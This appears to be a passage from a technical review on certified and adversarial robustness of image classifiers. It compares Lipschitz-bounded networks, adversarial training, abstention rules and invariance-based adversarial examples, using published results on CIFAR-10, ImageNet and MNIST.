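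The 1-Lipschitz layers therefore account for about one percentage point of the lost clean accuracy (93.2% against 94%), and requiring a margin accounts for the other 16. The feature view predicts this result, but it would also occur if images contained enough robust patterns and training failed to find them.

Some of the low accuracy in earlier work came from using the standard cross-entropy loss without tuning it. Béthune and colleagues point out that a 1-Lipschitz network's scores cannot differ by much, so this loss never gets close to zero. Training therefore keeps pushing for larger margins on images the network already labels correctly, which sometimes makes it worse on harder ones. Multiplying the scores by a constant τ inside the loss has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ. With the loss tuned, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

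In the LiST paper, which is more recent than LipNeXt, Chiron and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 design with eight Lipschitz constants. Their networks are smaller than LipNeXt and do not match its results, but the comparison isolates the effect of the constant. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a radius of 0.5. The table shows five of the eight constants.

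| Network (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% |
| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 93.0% | none | 0.3% |
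| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 87.0% | none | 61.9% |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improved all three measures, including clean accuracy by 15 points, so the low accuracy at L = 1 was not necessary for robustness. Beyond 4, clean accuracy kept rising while certified robust accuracy (CRA) collapsed. A network with L = 128 needs a margin of about 25.6 to certify a radius of 36/255, but the cross-entropy loss on an image is below 0.01 at a margin of 5, so it provides almost no gradient to raise the margin from 5 to 25.

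LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) adjusts the network's Lipschitz constant L during training. After each pass through the data, it computes the temperature T that best matches the network's confidence to its accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training images, then divides L by T. T is above 1 when the network is overconfident, so L falls, and L rises when the network is underconfident. Starting values of L between 0.01 and 10 all led to final values within 3% of each other, near 35 on CIFAR-10.

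That constant gives high clean accuracy but certifies few pictures. To certify more, Chiron and colleagues subtract an offset of 3 from the correct class's score during training, which forces the network to put that class further ahead. The results are close to those of the network with L = 4. LiST therefore spares researchers a search over constants, but the trade-off between clean accuracy and CRA remains.

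### Loose certificates

Loose certificates may account for part of the gap between clean accuracy and CRA, but at most the difference between CRA and accuracy under a strong attack. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) measured both in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* for an enlarged LiResNet with 87.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Radius | CRA | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference |
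|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 78.1% | 82.3% | 4.2 points |
| 72/255 | 66.6% | 76.4% | 9.8 points |
| 108/255 | 53.5% | 69.6% | 16.1 points |

At 36/255, loose certificates explain at most 4.2 of the 8.9 points between clean accuracy and CRA. The attack fools the network on the pictures that make up the other 4.7 points, so no proof could certify them. The differences at this radius were similar on CIFAR-100 (5.4 points) and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet (5.9 points).

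Certificates become much looser when the Lipschitz constant is large. Chiron and colleagues' network with L = 128 had a CRA of 0.8% at a radius of 36/255, yet AutoAttack failed on 32.8% of pictures at the larger radius of 0.5. Roughly a third of the pictures or more should therefore also be safe at 36/255. The bound of 128 must be far above the network's slopes near those pictures.

A loose bound can also lower clean accuracy indirectly. Training for a certified margin pushes the decision boundary further from an image than real robustness at ε requires, and the network may give up a useful feature as a result. But looseness is a property of the proof, not of the network's sensitivity, so it does not favour either view of where that sensitivity comes from. It does mean that real robustness lowers accuracy less than a low CRA suggests.

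### Robustness without a bound

Adversarially trained networks have no Lipschitz bound, so they can be used to estimate how much accuracy networks lose from robustness alone. In the comparison by Chiron and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 6 points, and the network was 61.9% accurate under attacks of size 0.5. The bounded network that did best under the same attacks lost 16 points of clean accuracy and was 53.0% accurate under attack. The architectures differ, since a bounded network cannot use ordinary batch normalisation. Still, a network can be more robust than these bounded ones against the best available attacks and lose much less clean accuracy.

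The contrast is sharper on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 62.8% after adversarial training at ε = 3. LipNeXt, which has 2 billion parameters, reached only 57.0%, though it was trained for margins of at most 1.5 times its test radius, or about 0.21. If LipNeXt lost accuracy only by avoiding fragile features, it should be more accurate than the ResNet-50, because perturbations of size 0.21 can reverse fewer features than perturbations of size 3.

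Adversarial training doesn't remove every fragile feature, and a network trained at ε = 3 still mislabels many pictures under attack at that radius. The comparison therefore doesn't measure exactly how much accuracy a network must lose to be robust. But it is evidence against attributing the whole ImageNet gap to information that robust networks cannot use. Some of the gap probably comes from the layers, the training, or the requirement that the slope stay low everywhere instead of only near real photographs. A supporter of the sensitivity view could expect better methods to recover that part.

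### Layers and capacity

The formula used to keep the layers 1-Lipschitz seems to matter little. Hu and colleagues list results for seven earlier methods, all trained with generated images and using between 59 and 83 million parameters. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 85.4% to 87.2%, and CRA from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley layers reached 61.4% CRA in 2021 and 77.7% in this newer set-up.

Similar results from very different methods would suggest that the limit comes from the data, as the feature view predicts. Prach and Lampert note that methods with very different memory and computing needs reached similar robust accuracy in an earlier comparison, and they suspect a more fundamental barrier. But all seven networks in the newer comparison were of similar size, so they might share a limit on capacity, the ability to fit the training data.

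Hu and colleagues (2023) report that LiResNet stops improving after about a dozen blocks, when its capacity is still too small to overfit even CIFAR-10. They attribute this to looseness in each layer's bound, which multiplies through the layers and forces a deeper network to be smoother than the nominal constant requires. They therefore added eight fully connected layers at the end of the network, which added many parameters but little computation. This raised certified robust accuracy from 70.0% to 73.4%. Sixteen layers gave 73.7%, and orthogonal weights and residual connections brought the eight-layer version to 75.6%.

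Prach and Lampert found overfitting rather than underfitting. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes with a large-margin loss and without the usual random crops and flips. A fully connected network reached almost perfect CRA on the training set even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius, but its CRA on test images was far lower at every radius. So a bounded network can robustly classify the 50,000 training images but generalizes poorly to new ones.

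The two findings are easier to reconcile if capacity includes training time. Prach and Lampert had to train for a very long time to fit the images robustly, and leaving out the crops and flips made this easier. They also warn that fitting 50,000 images doesn't show that a network could fit all possible images. With far more data, they expect larger networks to help.

LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 support this. Increasing its size from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% and CRA at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered CRA at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues report that still larger networks gain clean accuracy but lose CRA unless training also includes generated images. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones.

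Larger networks still do better on ImageNet, which has far more pictures and classes. To measure the effect, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 of its 1,000 classes for a radius of 1. All five networks in the table have 32 layers. Each step multiplies the width by about 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of parameters.

| Width | Clean accuracy | CRA at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
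| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of width added about 2.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points of CRA, with no sign of levelling off. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 128 layers added 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of CRA. On all 1,000 classes at 36/255, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of CRA. If that rate continued, gaining 19 more points of clean accuracy would take about 17 more doublings of the parameter count, so size alone is not a practical way to close the ImageNet gap.

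The capacity explanation favours the sensitivity view, because it attributes part of the accuracy gap to a lack of capacity, which engineers can fix. It also agrees with the law of robustness, under which a network needs more parameters to fit data smoothly than just to fit it. On CIFAR-10, however, capacity explained only part of the gap.

### Training data

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes over the smaller subsets so that every network had the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy (CRA) by about 5 points. Increasing only the computation helped much less, and the gains levelled off.

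The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, although the curve flattened on MNIST as CRA approached 100%. Convolutional and fully connected networks had very similar CRA when trained long enough. This is surprising because convolutional structure helps greatly in ordinary image classification. The similarity suggests that the structure mainly helps a network learn patterns it cannot use once it needs a margin.

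If the 5 points per doubling continued, a network with 62% CRA would need between six and seven doublings, or about 4 million pictures, to reach 94%. Each doubling would add less before then, so the true number is larger. CRA may rise slowly because the distance from a test picture to its nearest training picture shrinks very slowly as the training set grows. Prach and Lampert estimate that this distance behaves as if CIFAR-10 pictures varied in about 28 dimensions, in which case doubling the training set shortens it by only about 2.4%. They calculate that bringing the nearest neighbour to a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ pictures. Distance-based classifiers like the one in Yang and colleagues' theorem are therefore impractical on CIFAR-10, and a learned robust classifier has to generalise from patterns instead of close matches.

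Generated images can add training data, though each one helps less than a real image. Trained only on real images, the enlarged LiResNet of Hu and colleagues had a CRA of 69.2% at 36/255. Adding a million generated images made the training set about 21 times larger, or 4.4 doublings, and raised CRA to 78.1%, about 2 points per doubling. Training only on generated images gave 75.4%, better than training only on real ones.

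The diffusion model behind this gain had learned from the same 50,000 training pictures. Hu and colleagues did add outside information by using a classifier pretrained on 940 million other pictures to remove the least convincing fifth of the generated images, but on CIFAR-10 this filter added less than half a point. Most of the gain must come from information already in the training set or from the diffusion model's built-in assumptions about pictures. So 50,000 real pictures allow a more robust classifier than direct training on them produces. This favours the sensitivity view, because part of the gap then comes from inefficient training.

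Hu and colleagues instead think generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. In their view, a bounded network uses much of its capacity to memorise unusual images and those close to the boundary, and a larger share of easy images leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary. They contrast this with ordinary training, where earlier researchers found that adding too many generated images lowered accuracy.

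LipNeXt used the same generated images and reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, within about a point of the small ordinary network. Its CRA of 81.7% is twenty points above Cayley's. If those results hold up, most CIFAR-10 pictures contain enough robust information for a correct label, and the task doesn't force an ordinary network to rely on fragile patterns. But the comparison isn't matched, because the small ordinary network had neither the generated images nor LipNeXt's 512 million parameters. The method has also helped much less on larger problems. On CIFAR-100, LipNeXt reached only 63.6% clean accuracy, while the classifier that Hu and colleagues used as a filter reached 86%, helped by pretraining on 940 million pictures.

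The effect of more data also depends on the loss. Chiron and colleagues trained LiST without an offset on between 1,000 and 50,000 images. From 5,000 to 50,000 images, clean accuracy rose from 71.7% to 86.9%, but accuracy under attack at 0.5 rose only from 39.6% to 41.5%. The networks also became steeper, as the Lipschitz constant set by LiST rose from 12.9 to 34.7. Prach and Lampert used a loss that requires a margin, and their networks' certified radii grew with more data.

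This result is a problem for the idea that too little data causes both steep slopes and reliance on fragile features. If it did, more data should have made the networks smoother even without a margin requirement. The constants in LiST are upper bounds, so the actual slopes may have risen less than the bounds did. The result still fits the feature view better, because a network learns to use fragile patterns more effectively when it gets more data and training doesn't discourage their use.

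### Overlapping classes

Some of the gap might be impossible to remove. If the same picture could belong to either of two classes, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, at a rate called the Bayes error. A robust classifier must also give the same answer to every picture within ε of an input, so it cannot be robustly correct on two pictures with different labels that are less than 2ε apart. The unavoidable error therefore grows with ε, which limits how many pictures any training method can certify.

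At the usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10, ε = 36/255, two pictures of different classes conflict only if they are less than 2ε, or about 0.28, apart. Huster and colleagues found that at least 95% of the known pictures are much further than that from any picture of another class, so conflicts among them are rare. Unseen pictures could lie closer together, but the accuracy of existing networks puts an upper bound on the error this can cause. LipNeXt correctly labels and certifies 81.7% of the test pictures, so the unavoidable error at this radius is at most about 18%. At ε = 0, ordinary networks reach 95% clean accuracy, so it is at most about 5%. The true values may be far lower, because both bounds come from imperfect networks.

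Chiron and colleagues describe a related effect. Where the probability of a label changes sharply between nearby pictures, a network with a low Lipschitz constant can't change its output as sharply, so it spreads its probability more evenly over the classes. This makes the network underconfident, and at L = 1 its average confidence was 23 points below its accuracy. Low confidence doesn't by itself produce wrong labels, since the correct class can still have the highest probability.

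The evidence for a ceiling is better in ℓ∞, where the perturbations are much larger. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The laws predict that robust accuracy will plateau near 90% as networks and datasets grow. According to Prach and Lampert, the group also concluded that matching human performance with current techniques would take far more computation than training a recent large language model.

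A perturbation of 8/255 in ℓ∞ can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, twelve times the radius of 36/255, so the 90% plateau does not limit the ℓ2 results. Even if there were a ceiling, it would not favour either view of the cause. If a perturbation can change a picture's true class, every accurate classifier changes its answer there, whatever its slope or learned features.

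## Whether low sensitivity is necessary, and whether it is enough

One compromise between the two views is that a network must be smooth to be robust, but smoothness isn't enough. Whether this is right depends on where the network has to be smooth, and on whether "robust" means that its answer is stable or that its answer is correct.

### Flat near the pictures, steep between them

A network is robust at a picture x with radius ε if its margin stays above zero everywhere within ε of x. Along any line out of x, the margin's average fall over that distance must therefore be below M(x)/ε per unit of distance, where M(x) is the margin at x. The ResNet-56 with a margin of 10.2 would need an average fall below about 72 to be robust to every perturbation of size 36/255, but in the worst direction its margin fell at about 146. Within ε of x, the margin may still rise steeply or fluctuate as long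 as it stays positive, and its slope farther away doesn't affect robustness at x.

Suppose inputs are single numbers, with every cat at −1 and every dog at +1. Let the score be −1 for inputs below −0.001, +1 for inputs above 0.001, and a straight line in between. The global Lipschitz constant is 1,000, but no perturbation smaller than 0.999 changes the score of any cat or dog. The local constant within 0.9 of any cat or dog is 0. A certificate based on the global constant would give a radius of only 0.001.

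Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe an MNIST classifier that sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1 before passing the image to a neural network. The thresholding function has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet the classifier is highly robust in ℓ∞ because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a moderate change doesn't push them across 0.5.

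So a robust network doesn't need a small global Lipschitz constant, but every robust two-class classifier has an equivalent version with one. Béthune and colleagues showed that the signed distance to the decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz score that leaves every label unchanged. Its magnitude is at least ε wherever the original classifier was robust at ε. For the cats and dogs on a line, the input itself is such a score. A global bound therefore rules out some ways of computing scores, but it doesn't rule out any robust two-class classifier. It can still reduce accuracy if versions with large constants are easier to find in training than those with small ones, which would help explain why an adversarially trained ResNet-50 beat the far larger LipNeXt on ImageNet.

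The usual argument that large weights make a network vulnerable is that large layer norms lead to a large global Lipschitz constant, which leads to large local constants near the data, which lead to changed predictions. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) shows that the first step can fail, because a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0. For example, if a network multiplies its input by 1,000, applies ReLU, multiplies by −1,000 and applies ReLU again, its output is always 0. The paper also proves that a robust classifier can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

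Adversarially trained networks seem to be steep in some places but gentle near the data. They have no global bound, and they usually contain normalisation layers. According to *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026), the worst-case input Lipschitz constant of networks with such layers can be exponentially large. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Chiron and colleagues was more accurate under attack than any of their bounded networks, and the local slopes that Yang and colleagues measured fell sharply under adversarial training. The evidence therefore supports low sensitivity as a necessary condition only near the data and relative to the margin.

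Another defence, randomized smoothing, works with any network, whatever its Lipschitz constant, and limits only the sensitivity of the final classifier. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the method adds random Gaussian noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the majority answer. The share of votes for a class can't change quickly as the picture changes, because the noisy copies of two nearby pictures largely overlap. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the slope of that share is at most about 0.4/σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.25. The certified radius grows with the confidence of the vote. The drawbacks are that the network has to run many times and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

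### Certified networks with large constants

A large global bound can also give a network a valid certificate. Losch, Stutz and colleagues argue in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* that many training losses push the constant too low. The usual losses have a fixed scale, so when the constant shrinks, the network's scores shrink with it, and some pictures remain too close to the boundary. Forcing the constant lower then makes the boundary overly smooth.

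They demonstrate this on two interleaved crescents of points in the plane, at least 0.3 apart. A seven-layer network trained with the GloRo loss for exactly that separation could no longer certify every point. When they trained it for a larger margin, its boundary became nearly a straight line, which cannot separate the crescents. Their own loss divides the scores by the network's Lipschitz constant K, so that it measures distances between inputs, and matches the steepness of the loss to the required margin. A slack parameter controls how heavily the loss penalises points inside the margin. With little slack, the network trained with this loss certified every point at the true separation.

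They compared the two losses on CIFAR-10, using two small convolutional networks. The table gives two constants because the loss divides the scores by a scale factor before turning them into probabilities. For GloRo that factor is 1, so the constants are the same.

| Network and loss | Constant of the scores | Constant after the loss's scaling | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
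| 6C2F, GloRo | 15.8 | 15.8 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| 6C2F, calibrated loss | 709.3 | 11.6 | 77.6% | 61.3% |
| 4C3F, GloRo | 7.4 | 7.4 | 77.4% | 59.6% |
| 4C3F, calibrated loss | 72.1 | 11.6 | 77.6% | 61.4% |

The network with a constant of 709 certifies more pictures than the one with a constant of 15.8, but most of the increase in the constant is rescaling, which changes neither labels nor certificates. The first network needs a margin of about 100 to certify a picture at radius 36/255, and it can reach that because the calibrated loss doesn't depend on the size of the scores.

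The constant after scaling is more informative. It rose in the 4C3F network and fell in the 6C2F network, while certified robust accuracy improved in both. In a 20-layer network built from 1-Lipschitz layers, the constant rose from 5.6 to 14.7, and certified robust accuracy at 36/255 rose from 62.6% to 64.2%. Losch and colleagues conclude that a higher constant helps if the network can separate the data well. They found no gain on CIFAR-10 for one bounded architecture whose loss already behaved like theirs, so the advantage seems to come from calibrating the loss rather than from a higher constant.

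The same comparison also includes a method that computes a local Lipschitz bound for each image. On the 6C2F network, its CRA was 60.7%, against 58.4% for GloRo and 61.3% for the calibrated loss, both of which use a global bound. If the global bound were the main limit on certified networks, a local bound should have helped more than a change of loss. But these networks learned under strong constraints, so the comparison doesn't show how much a certificate could gain from a network that is steep between the classes.

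### An attacker who can move the features any distance

Suppose a network's last hidden layer is so sensitive that an invisible change to a picture can move the features, the values in that layer, arbitrarily far. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) asked whether any rule for turning features into labels could still be robust. No rule could be if the attacker also chose the direction, so they assume that the attacker can move the features any distance, but only along a random line or within a random subspace of a few dimensions. The true label stays the same because the picture has barely changed.

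Even this weaker attacker succeeds against any classifier that must always name a class. In a ball in feature space large enough that all ordinary pictures lie close to its centre, at least one class fills no more than half of the volume. If the attacker starts from a picture of that class and moves far enough in a random direction, the picture ends up in another class's region with probability close to one half or more. Changing the shape of the boundary cannot protect every class, because giving one class more of the ball leaves less for the others.

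The situation changes if the rule may answer "don't know". Balcan and colleagues analyse a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example in feature space if the distance is below a threshold τ, and otherwise answers "don't know". An attacker then has to land within τ of an example of the wrong class. If that example is at distance D, a random line passes that close with probability roughly (τ/D)ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 512 and τ half of D, this is around 10⁻¹⁵⁴, so the total risk is negligible even with 50,000 training examples of other classes. The argument requires the classes to be well separated in feature space.

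They tested the rule on CIFAR-10, using features from a ResNet-18 with contrastive training, which pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes others apart. The attacker could move the features any distance in either direction along one random line. Some training pictures lie very close to pictures of another class. The last two rows show the results after removing training pictures within τ of a picture from another class.

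| Rule applied to the same features | Wrong, no attack | "Don't know", no attack | Wrong, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 5.6% | never | 100.0% |
| Nearest example, τ = 2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 33.4% |
| Nearest example, τ = 2, close pictures removed | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Nearest example, τ = 3, close pictures removed | 1.9% | 10.6% | 2.8% |

The third rule labels 92.6% of unperturbed pictures correctly and refuses to label 3.3%, while the attacker gets a wrong label in only 4.8% of cases. The features were just as easy to move as for the linear classifier, which failed every time. High sensitivity therefore doesn't guarantee vulnerability, which also depends on where the sensitive directions take the features and whether the final rule has to assign a label there.

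The result is weaker than it first appears, for two reasons. First, it counts a refusal as a failure for the attacker, but anyone who can push the features far away can make the rule refuse almost every picture, which for a medical scanner or a car may be nearly as harmful as a wrong label. Second, an ordinary attack on an image classifier follows the gradient that raises another class's score, rather than a random direction. If the perturbation also contains useful features of that class, as the training experiments with wrong labels suggest, it should move the picture's features close to real examples of that class, where the nearest-example rule would confidently give the wrong answer.

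Balcan and colleagues allow the attacker some control. If the attacker's directions are random but up to κ times more concentrated than uniform ones, the error bound grows in proportion to κ. They published a later version as *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2023). In their slides for *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?* (2024), they answer no if the attacker is worst-case or the classifier can't refuse, and possibly yes if the attacker is partly random and the classifier can refuse. This result doesn't replace Lipschitz certificates, which are guarantees against worst-case attackers.

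### Placing the boundary and smoothing around it

Low slope alone can't produce a robust classifier, since one that gives every picture the same label has zero slope. Something else has to put the boundary in the right place. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, separate how adversarial training lowers the slope from how it places the boundary.

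If ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear within ε of a picture x, the worst loss there, which adversarial training minimises, is approximately

loss at x + ε · ‖slope of the loss at x‖.

For an ℓ2 attacker, the norm of the slope is its Euclidean length. For an ℓ∞ attacker, it is the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixel values, the same sum by which many small changes add up in the linear score of Goodfellow and colleagues. Ordinary training minimises the loss at x, which places the boundary by rewarding correct labels. The slope term smooths the scores around each picture.

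TRADES contains the same two parts more explicitly, with a weight β on the smoothing part. For two classes, the classifier approaches the one with the best clean accuracy as β approaches 0, and one that always gives the same answer as β grows without limit. Between these extremes, training needs both terms.

Helland and VanHoudnos also consider defensive distillation, which trains a new network on softened predictions of an old one. The softened predictions are closer to equal across the classes, which makes the new network smoother. Yet the method is ineffective against adversarial examples, probably because softening shrinks the gaps between scores along with the slopes, as dividing all the scores by a constant does. If so, distillation smooths the network without moving its decision boundary farther from the inputs.

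The separation is only approximate. At the radii used in practice, a network isn't close to linear between a picture and its adversarial example. The smoothing term also affects where the decision boundary goes, as the weight penalty did in the classifier of 3s and 7s. Still, the decomposition shows that adversarial training gets its labels from the ordinary loss. The smoothing term contains no information about which class is right, and it extends whatever label the network gives a picture to the pictures around it.

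That extension has a visible effect. When Helland and VanHoudnos perturbed a picture of a bird to make an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classify it as a ship, the picture looked more and more like a ship as they allowed larger perturbations. With an ordinary network, it still looked like a noisy bird. Crossing the robust network's boundary takes a change that people also associate with the new class, as one would hope. A problem arises when the picture already looks like the new class to people but the network still assigns it to the old one.

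### Stable where the label should change

In an invariance-based adversarial example, someone changes a picture so that people now see a different object, but the classifier keeps its old answer. Low sensitivity doesn't protect against this error, because the classifier reacts too little to the change.

Jacobsen and colleagues give a geometric example in which a classifier must tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and share a centre, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier compares the length of the first 490 coordinates with a threshold and ignores the last ten. It is almost perfect on test points, and its score has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But stretching only the last ten coordinates of a typical point on the inner sphere can move it to the outer sphere, a distance of about 0.7, without changing the score. The move is longer than any radius the classifier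 can certify at that point, so no certificate is wrong. The example shows only that a classifier can be smooth and accurate on the data while ignoring part of what defines the classes.

A wrong answer within the certified radius is more serious. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such cases in MNIST, where researchers had certified unusually large radii. They started with a handwritten digit and searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They moved the original towards that digit, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4 of its range. One of the team also edited digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones, and the attack counted as successful if at least 70%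 of them agreed on a new label. People essentially never relabelled unmodified digits.

| Largest change per pixel | Relabelled by people, automated attack | Relabelled by people, edited by hand | Ordinary network gives the new label | Adversarially trained network (ε = 0.3) gives the new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The last two columns cover only the automated examples that changed people's answers. The ordinary network often followed people to the new label, and the adversarially trained one rarely did. At 0.3 it kept the old label on every one of them, as its training had taught it to. (A change of 0.4 is outside the range it learned to resist.)

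The strongest test used a pretrained network proven to keep the correct label for 87% of MNIST test digits under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples of that size, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time and the labels people gave the changed images 63% of the time. On the 50 examples edited by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same even when people think it should change. A certificate from a margin and a Lipschitz constant would have the same consequence at that radius, because it also guarantees a constant answer.

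This weakens certified robust accuracy as a measure at large radii, because it rewards a network for keeping the original label everywhere within ε, even where that label is no longer right. It also weakens the argument from separation. Yang and colleagues' measurements show that the MNIST digits are far enough apart for a classifier to be robust to changes of up to 0.369, but people saw a different digit after changes of 0.3. So there are images within 0.3 of each other that people would label differently, but the dataset doesn't contain such pairs.

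Only 21 automated examples changed people's answers at 0.3, so the ordinary network's 33% is just seven of them. In the earlier study by Jacobsen and colleagues, the ordinary network kept the old label on all the successful ℓ∞ examples, as the robust ones did, so an ordinary network's advantage depends on which one you pick. The evidence for a trend is better. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks for increasing radii, agreement with people fell as the radius rose, and even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

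### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues suggest how a network could learn to ignore a real change of class and still be accurate on test pictures. It could rely on patterns that predict the label in the dataset and resist large perturbations, but have little to do with what people mean by the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 and hardly changes under ℓ∞ noise of 0.4, but nobody would define an 8 that way.

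Their model has one feature that defines the true class, with values of +0.5 and −0.5, and another that is almost unrelated to the class in the real world, with values of +1 and −1. Collecting and cleaning the data makes the unrelated feature agree with the class in, say, 95% of examples. If the required robustness radius is below 0.5, a classifier can use the real feature. If it is 0.99, an attacker can reverse the real feature but not the accidental one, so a robust classifier uses the accidental one. That classifier has about 95% robust accuracy on this dataset, even though it ignores the feature that determines the true label.

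This extends the feature view beyond what its defenders emphasised. Requiring a large margin can remove a class's defining features as well as faint ones, and leave the network with large, stable patterns that only happen to correlate with the class in the dataset. The thresholding classifier for MNIST shows a simpler version of this problem. If someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes in grey just below 0.5, people see a 4, but the threshold erases the strokes, so the network can't distinguish the picture from the original 1.

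Training data can correct some of this. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker could also rotate and shift, which made accidental patterns less reliable. The networks' labels matched people's more often, but at large radii they still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes training directly on digits whose class has changed. The algorithm that makes these digits can't guarantee that the class has changed, so ten people labelled 500 of them. Such labels would be hard to collect for every picture and every direction of change.

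### The choice of norm and radius

A defender of Lipschitz bounds can reply that the problem in these cases is the choice of norm and radius, not the bound itself. Mathematically, this is correct. The signed distance to the true boundary between two classes, as people would draw it, is a 1-Lipschitz score whose certified radius never extends past that boundary. A Lipschitz bound therefore never forces a classifier to ignore a real change of class. The problem arises when the training loss also enforces the same margin ε for every picture, including pictures whose true class changes within ε.

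The radii in common use are also much smaller than the ones in the MNIST experiments. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the main object in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple and in another with a strawberry, using perturbations with ℓ2 sizes of 19 and 22, more than a hundred times the usual certified radius of 36/255. On CIFAR-10, they cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, three times the usual 8/255, reliably fooled people. Perturbations of the usual sizes probably rarely change a picture's true class, so when the theorem guarantees that a label will stay the same, it nearly always should.

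But small radii do not prevent other errors, and no single radius is right for every picture. Random noise of size 19 on the ImageNet photograph is barely visible, while the pineapple change, which is the same size, replaces the object. A classifier that is stable under every perturbation of that size fails to detect the pineapple, and one that isn't may change its answer because of the noise. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so the safe radius varies from class to class. A photograph with a small object has a smaller safe radius than one in which the object fills the frame.

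A better norm would solve this if, under that norm, every picture were closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given that distance and one labelled example per class, a classifier could pick the class of the nearest example and always be right. Finding the correct distance first and then using a Lipschitz bound to get a robust classifier is therefore no easier than solving the classification task directly.

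The reply therefore supports only the claim that, within a radius small enough that the true label doesn't change, a correct prediction and a low slope relative to the margin are enough for robustness. The margin certificate proves this. Beyond that radius, a network has to react to some changes and ignore others of the same size. A Lipschitz bound limits sensitivity equally in all directions, so the network has to learn from its training data alone which changes matter.
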